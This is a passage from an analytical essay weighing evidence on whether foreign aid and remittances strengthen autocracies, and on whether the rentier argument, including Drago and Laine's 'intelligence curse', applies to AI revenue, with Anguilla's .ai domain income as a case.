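Another possible way to reconcile the findings is that aid strengthens a country's existing political system. Dutta, Leeson and Williamson (2013), in *The Amplification Effect*, studied 124 countries from 1960 to 2009 and concluded that aid makes democracies more democratic and dictatorships more dictatorial. This is plausible because a democratic government is under more pressure to spend aid as intended, but the study classifies countries as democracies or dictatorships by their Polity scores in a five-year period, then tries to explain those same scores. Countries classified as democracies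 have higher scores by construction, so the basic estimates would show some amplification even if aid had no effect. Djankov and colleagues also found that aid did harm even in countries that started with above-average democracy.

### When donors can make credible threats

In *Aid and democracy redux* (2014), Kersting and Kilby dispute the curse of aid more directly. They found that, among 122 countries between 1972 and 2011, those that received more aid made more progress towards democracy. An earlier, much-cited study by the World Bank economist Stephen Knack had found no link. Both studies used ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political rights and civil liberties, but Kersting and Kilby took account of how its experts arrive at the grades. They argue that ignoring this biases a study towards finding no effect. Even so, they describe the long-run effect as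 "fairly small" in *Perceptions Matter* (2014), their summary for a general audience.

Their explanation is that aid gives donors leverage. Some donors always consider democracy when they allocate aid. Others ignore it when the recipient is strategically important, so their threats to cut off an ally are not credible. In yearly data for 156 countries from 1985 to 2011, Kersting and Kilby found that governments became more democratic in response to the prospect of more aid. The effect was large, but only where the threat was credible.

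This differs from Bermeo's explanation because leverage can work even when the aid is fully fungible. A government that wants the money badly enough will hold elections to get it, and it has more to lose when it can spend the money freely.

### Strategic rents

Leverage and fungibility both imply that aid to allies should do the most harm, because a donor that needs an ally cannot easily make demands of it. Bermeo tested this by separating out the five countries that received the most American military aid each year. Her measure of aid excludes military aid. After the Cold War, more aid made democratic change less likely in these countries, though not in others. Oil had much the same effect in allies as elsewhere. In these few countries, then, aid seems to work roughly as the rentier argument predicts.

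The result depends on very little data. Five countries a year from 1993 to 2010 make at most 90 cases, and the average rate implies only about four democratic changes among them. The pattern is similar for the top ten recipients, which supports the result somewhat. Economic and military aid also tend to rise together, so protection may explain part of the result.

"The Curse of Aid" may partly measure the effect of strategic rents. An instrumental-variable estimate reflects the kind of aid that the instruments predict, and the paper's instruments include markers for Egypt, the Franc Zone and Central America because donors had strategic interests there. If the result is partly about strategic rents, Djankov and colleagues disagree with their critics less than it appears.

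Mobutu Sese Seko's Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, is the standard example. It received hundreds of millions of dollars a year for supporting the fight against communists in Angola's civil war, and by Bermeo's account, donors must have had a good idea of how Mobutu used the money. He lost most of his value to them when the Soviet Union collapsed. A rebel army, rather than voters, removed him from power in 1997, so the end of a strategic rent does not by itself bring democracy.

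Jordan has received such money for longer and still does. Aid equalled about 24 percent of its GDP in the early 1960s (Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, *Does Foreign Aid Help?*, 2006) and averaged 7 percent from 1970 to 1999. Outside income fell in the 1980s, but Jordan's democracy score rose only from 1 to 2 out of 10 in the early 1990s, and the king still appoints the prime minister.

Jordan fits the prediction, but the Philippines and Pakistan do not. Bermeo lists all three, along with Egypt, as countries to which several donors gave large amounts in the 1980s. Ferdinand Marcos lost power in the Philippines in 1986, and Pakistan returned to elected government in 1988. Strategic payments may improve a ruler's chances of staying in power, but they did not prevent either transition.

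### Recent reviews

The most systematic review of the field is *Does aid support democracy?* by Gisselquist, Niño-Zarazúa and Samarin (2021). They distinguish democracy aid, which supports areas such as elections, courts, independent media and civil society groups, from developmental aid, which covers most of the rest. They conclude that democracy aid generally helps democracy, while developmental aid has a weaker positive link that depends on circumstances and takes longer to appear.

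Niño-Zarazúa, Horigoshi and Gisselquist (2022), in *Aid's impact on democracy*, studied 148 countries from 1995 to 2018 and found that aid had a modest positive effect on democracy. The effect was stronger for democracy aid, and they found no evidence that either democracy aid or aid overall did harm. Democracy aid did more to support countries that were already becoming democratic than to stop others from sliding back. The benefits were much weaker under military rule or where the parliamentary opposition was weak. Jones and Tarp had also found a small positive effect for 1983 to 2010, mainly from steady aid for better governance.

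Developmental aid is a better test of the rentier argument than democracy aid, and since the Cold War it has not made countries less democratic on average. Democracy aid made up only about a tenth of the main donor countries' aid in 2018, and when it goes to newspapers or election monitors it is not government revenue. Kelemen and Knutsen (2026), in *Democracy Aid*, recommend sending it through civil society partly because such money is less fungible. The success of democracy aid is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a government receives money to spend as it likes.

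That may depend on donors continuing to care whether their aid props up dictators. In early 2025 the United States, long the largest single donor of democracy aid, cancelled 97 percent of its projects for democracy, human rights, governance and peacebuilding, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025). Kelemen and Knutsen cite a study which found that regimes became more repressive after donors abruptly reduced support for civil society. In Bermeo's model, a donor that minds less about propping up dictators has a lower β and again prefers to pay for favours with fungible aid, as donors did during the Cold War.

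## Money that reaches private hands first: remittances and revenue from AI

The simple form of the rentier argument predicts that remittances will not protect rulers, because the money goes to families. Researchers disagree about whether this prediction is correct. The answer also matters for AI, because most AI revenue goes first to private recipients too, though these are companies rather than families.

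### How remittances might protect a ruler

*The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income* (Ahmed 2012) argues that autocrats benefit indirectly from remittances, by moving money from public services to patronage once families buy their own schooling and health care. Suppose a government with a budget of 100 spends 40 on schools and clinics. Migrants send home 20, and their families spend 10 of it on private schools and doctors. The government can then cut its spending on these services to 30 and put the other 10 into patronage, without taking any of the migrants' money or raising taxes.

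Ahmed studied government turnover in 97 countries between 1975 and 2004. In the more autocratic ones, more income from aid and remittances was associated with fewer changes of government, fewer regime collapses and less political unrest. Because unrest might affect how much money arrives, Ahmed also tested the relationship using the oil price. When oil was expensive, the Gulf states gave more aid to poor Muslim countries, and migrant workers from those countries sent more money home, regardless of politics in the countries receiving it. This test gave similar results.

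In *Aid Is Not Oil*, Bermeo reran Ahmed's analysis and found several faults. Ahmed had converted the Polity score into an autocracy scale on which the step from −10 to −9 counts as 0.5 and the step from 9 to 10 as 0.002. These values fit the formula 1/(Polity + 11), which would give a country in the middle of the Polity range 0.09, close to the 0.048 of a full democracy. The scale therefore mostly separates a few very closed regimes from everyone else. The analysis also mistimed the scores. Polity rates countries as they stand on 31 December, so if a government fell in June, the analysis used its successor's score. Finally, the method dropped every country whose government never changed, which cut the sample from 120 countries to 97 and removed some of the most durable governments.

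Bermeo also objects to treating aid and remittances as one kind of income. When Ahmed entered them separately, neither had a significant effect. He pooled them because the two estimates did not differ significantly, but that is weak evidence of equal effects when both estimates are imprecise. After correcting the scale and timing and keeping the dropped countries, Bermeo found no significant evidence that aid protects autocrats. High oil prices raised aid and remittances together, so the oil-price test can't show whether aid to governments or remittances to families kept rulers in office.

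In *Remittances Deteriorate Governance* (2013), Ahmed used distance from the Gulf to try to isolate the effect of remittances. Jordan, 765 miles from Mecca, received remittances worth 17.7 percent of GDP on average, while Bangladesh, 3,212 miles away, received 3 percent. A rise in the oil price should therefore bring more money to Jordan than to Bangladesh. Ahmed used this difference to estimate that a large increase in remittances (one standard deviation) raised corruption by 1.5 points on a 6-point scale, roughly the gap between Costa Rica and Sri Lanka. Public services also seemed to shrink, as one would expect from his argument.

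The sample has 57 countries, but the method relies on about sixteen Muslim ones, and of those only Djibouti, Jordan, Lebanon and Sudan are within 1,000 miles of Mecca. Ahmed adjusted for aid, trade and prices, which also change with the oil price. But with so few countries near the Gulf, the civil wars in Lebanon and Sudan could have affected the estimate a good deal.

### How remittances might weaken one

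Abel Escribà-Folch, Covadonga Meseguer and Joseph Wright also start from the idea that families with money from abroad need the state less, but they draw the opposite conclusion. In *Remittances and democratization* (2015), they argue that remittances threaten autocracies run by a ruling party, because such parties keep voters loyal by distributing benefits widely. A family that doesn't need these benefits is freer to vote for someone else. Their evidence suggests that remittances make a transition to democracy more likely in these regimes.

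Remittances may also pay for protest. In *Remittances and Protest in Dictatorships*, the same researchers studied 102 countries from 1976 to 2010 and found that remittances made protests against the government more likely in autocracies but not in democracies. They also found that in eight autocracies in sub-Saharan Africa in 2008, people who received remittances were more likely to protest, but only in districts that favoured the opposition.

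This contrast between districts makes it less likely that remittances simply go to people who are politically active anyway, since such people should be more active than others in every district. But relatives abroad could be sending political ideas along with the money, and those ideas could spread mainly where the government is already unpopular.

Both accounts could be right about different regimes. A king or military ruler who depends on a small circle of supporters can neglect schools and reward those supporters. A ruling party that needs millions of votes loses some of its hold on voters when they stop needing its help. But the two accounts cannot both describe the average effect on corruption, and the newest evidence goes against Ahmed. *Do Foreign Remittances Fuel or Fight Against Corruption?* (2026), a study of developing countries over many years, found that remittances improve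 the control of corruption. The improvement was smaller in richer and more democratic countries, whereas Ahmed's argument predicts the worst results where democracy is weak.

On balance, the evidence that remittances entrench rulers is weaker than the evidence that they help opponents. This fits the simple form of the rentier argument, in which the political effect of money depends on whether the government or its citizens receive it.

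### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the rentier argument to AI in an essay series, *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that states and companies, which they call "powerful actors", look after ordinary people because people bring in money as taxpayers and workers, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A state funded by income tax earns more when its citizens are healthy and educated, so it has much more reason to build schools and fair courts than a state funded by oil.

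Drago and Laine argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do people's jobs better and more cheaply, would put other states in the same position. AGI takes enormous capital to build, so a few companies and states would control it. They would earn money from it without needing workers, and so would "lose their incentives to invest in people". Drago and Laine expect this to be worse than the resource curse, because oil eventually runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving.

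Drago and Laine also write that the curse is taking hold if other countries come to depend on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But Norway is one of the best-governed countries in the world, so heavy dependence on one source of revenue doesn't by itself show that a government has stopped caring about its people.

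Drago and Laine's argument also differs from the second premise of rentier theory, that citizens who pay less tax demand less. They argue that citizens may demand as much as ever but have nothing the state needs. Experiments on whether taxpayers are more demanding therefore can't refute their argument. The property tax in Kananga is more relevant because it gave residents something to withhold.

### Sales without profit

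A company can have large sales and earn no rent. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has large sales but even larger costs, so a tax on its profits would raise nothing for now.

OpenAI may be investing for later profits. But chip makers could end up with much of the rent, or competition could keep AI prices close to cost, which would benefit customers instead. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to collect rents from the whole economy, which assumes that customers will have few alternatives.

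Even high profits are not all rent. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish rent from the normal return on capital, the return investors require to take a risk. Someone who backs ten AI companies and loses everything on nine needs a very high return on the tenth. Taxing rent does not discourage investment, but taxing the normal return does, and the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

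### Taxing AI companies

If AI companies become very profitable, the governments that can tax them may come to depend on a few large payers with small workforces. Oil revenue is the closest precedent, but an AI company is not tied to one place as an oil field is. It can shift its profits or build its next data centre abroad, so a government that depends on it has to keep it content.

An AI company whose taxes fund a government can be like an aid donor, which can attach conditions and stop paying. Donors sometimes use that power to press for elections, but a company is more likely to want cheap electricity and light regulation. Countries without AI companies to tax could lose tax revenue from wages and have nothing to replace it.

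Existing corporate taxes may also raise less than expected for companies of this size. Korinek and Lockwood explain that companies can deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, which exempts most of the normal return on investment from tax. An AI company that keeps buying chips could pay little tax for years.

### Fees and ownership: the case of Anguilla

A state can also own AI companies or charge them for something they want. A state-owned AI company would resemble a state oil company, except that a competitor's better model could make the state's company worthless. Fees are more like Suez Canal tolls, and one government already earns a large part of its income by charging AI companies.

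Anguilla, a British territory of about 15,000 people in the Caribbean, owns the internet addresses that end in .ai. According to UWI Five Islands' *Anguilla Strikes Digital Gold*, they rarely supplied more than 5 percent of government revenue before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Anguilla Focus reported in *.ai domain surge brings EC$230m windfall to Anguilla in 2025* that they brought in 104 million East Caribbean dollars (EC$) in 2024 and EC$230.5 million, or about 85 million US dollars, in 2025. The 2025 sum was about 40 percent of government revenue.

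Income from .ai domains is still growing. The minister responsible put it at EC$196.8 million for the first half of 2026, according to Anguilla Focus' *.ai revenue on course to surpass 2025* (2026). At that rate, .ai will earn more in 2026 than the EC$286.2 million forecast for all taxes in the Government of Anguilla's *2026 Budget Address* (2025).

Some of the .ai revenue has replaced taxes. In August 2025 the government removed its goods and services tax from goods and replaced the 13 percent charge at the ports with a 9 percent one, as Anguilla Focus reported in *Anguilla House of Assembly passes major tax reforms*. The government's earlier plan for 2025 gives a rough idea of what it would otherwise have collected. It had planned for EC$335.5 million in taxes and EC$132 million from .ai. By November it expected only EC$289.3 million in taxes, while .ai went on to earn EC$230.5 million.

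Taxes were about EC$46 million below plan, and .ai income was EC$98 million above it. Imports were also weaker than expected, so the tax cut probably cost the government less than half of the unexpected .ai income. That share could still be several times the ten cents per dollar that Benedek and colleagues estimated for aid. Much of the rest went unspent, and the ECCB (2026), the region's central bank, put the government's 2025 surplus at 12.1 percent of GDP.

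The rest of the rentier argument does not fit Anguilla well. Relief from the goods and services tax was the main campaign promise of the opposition party led by Cora Richardson-Hodge, according to The Anguillian's *Premier and Minister of Finance Says She Is Proud* (2026). The party won eight of the eleven elected seats in early 2025, defeating a government that had enjoyed two years of soaring .ai income. Voters got their tax cut by changing the government. The new government has since held the island's first public survey on the budget and begun planning a sovereign wealth fund.

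Anguilla is a very small case. It held competitive elections before the .ai money came, and a British governor shares power with its elected ministers. The .ai boom also doesn't test what happens when machines replace workers, because tourism and construction still drive the economy and the 2026 budget pays for additional police officers and nurses.

### Payments to households

AI money could also go to households, as a public dividend or as returns on shares they own, and the government could then tax their spending. This would resemble remittances if the income were beyond the government's control. A minister can't easily stop a migrant in Kuwait from sending money to a brother in the opposition, but can remove the brother from the dividend list. A dividend that the government can withdraw is closer to the benefits ruling parties use to keep voters loyal. Families would have more independence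 if they owned shares outright, although a government could still confiscate the shares.

Korinek and Lockwood show why governments might turn to taxing household spending. In their model, owners of capital receive a share α of the economy's output and workers receive 1 − α. A tax on wages at rate τ therefore raises revenue equal to τ(1 − α) of output. If workers receive 60 percent of output, a 40 percent tax raises 24 percent of output. If their share falls to 10 percent, the same tax raises only 4 percent.

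A tax on consumption also reaches people who live on their wealth. In the model, a permanent 25 percent consumption tax is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. A consumption tax would still raise too little if AI systems, or owners who already had everything they wanted, reinvested most of what the economy produced. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax AI capital directly. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4 percent.

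A government could therefore go on taxing citizens who earned no wages, so the first premise need not come true. But people who live on a government payment have little to bargain with, because the government can reduce the payment if they refuse to pay the tax. The model also assumes a government that wants to make its citizens as well off as possible, and shows how it could raise the money to do so. The rentier argument concerns governments that would rather keep the money.

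### Rulers who no longer need people

States funded by aid or remittances still need workers, soldiers and officials. Mobutu received outside money for decades but still lost power when his army failed to stop the rebels. Drago and Laine suppose that AI and robots will replace people in the army and the bureaucracy as well as in the economy. A ruler would then have fewer supporters to pay, so even patronage, which shares some of the money, might shrink. The main limit on the analogy between these revenues and AI revenue is that no study of aid or remittances has covered a state with so little need for people.

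The need for people may explain much of how existing rentier states behave. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries had resource rents of slightly over 8,000 dollars per person, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that Gulf monarchies such as Oman built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt.

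Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would also remedy the intelligence curse, because AI surveillance could detect most threats early and cheap armed drones could defeat an uprising. They add that a ruler who gives in to protesters can return to repression later.

Another objection is that people will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. Korinek and Lockwood also think demand for some human work may survive very capable machines. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want human teachers, but the state will have no reason to fund the schools. This reply is less convincing for democracies, which spend heavily on pensions for people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote. It would hold there only if citizens lost their political power along with their jobs.

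Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. Drago and Laine accept that good government protected it, but say that it was a stable democracy with capable officials before it found oil, which is true of few countries. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is somewhat reassuring for the United States, where OpenAI is based. But Norway kept taxing wages and employing its citizens after it found oil, so its experience does not show what would happen to a democracy that no longer needed its citizens' work.
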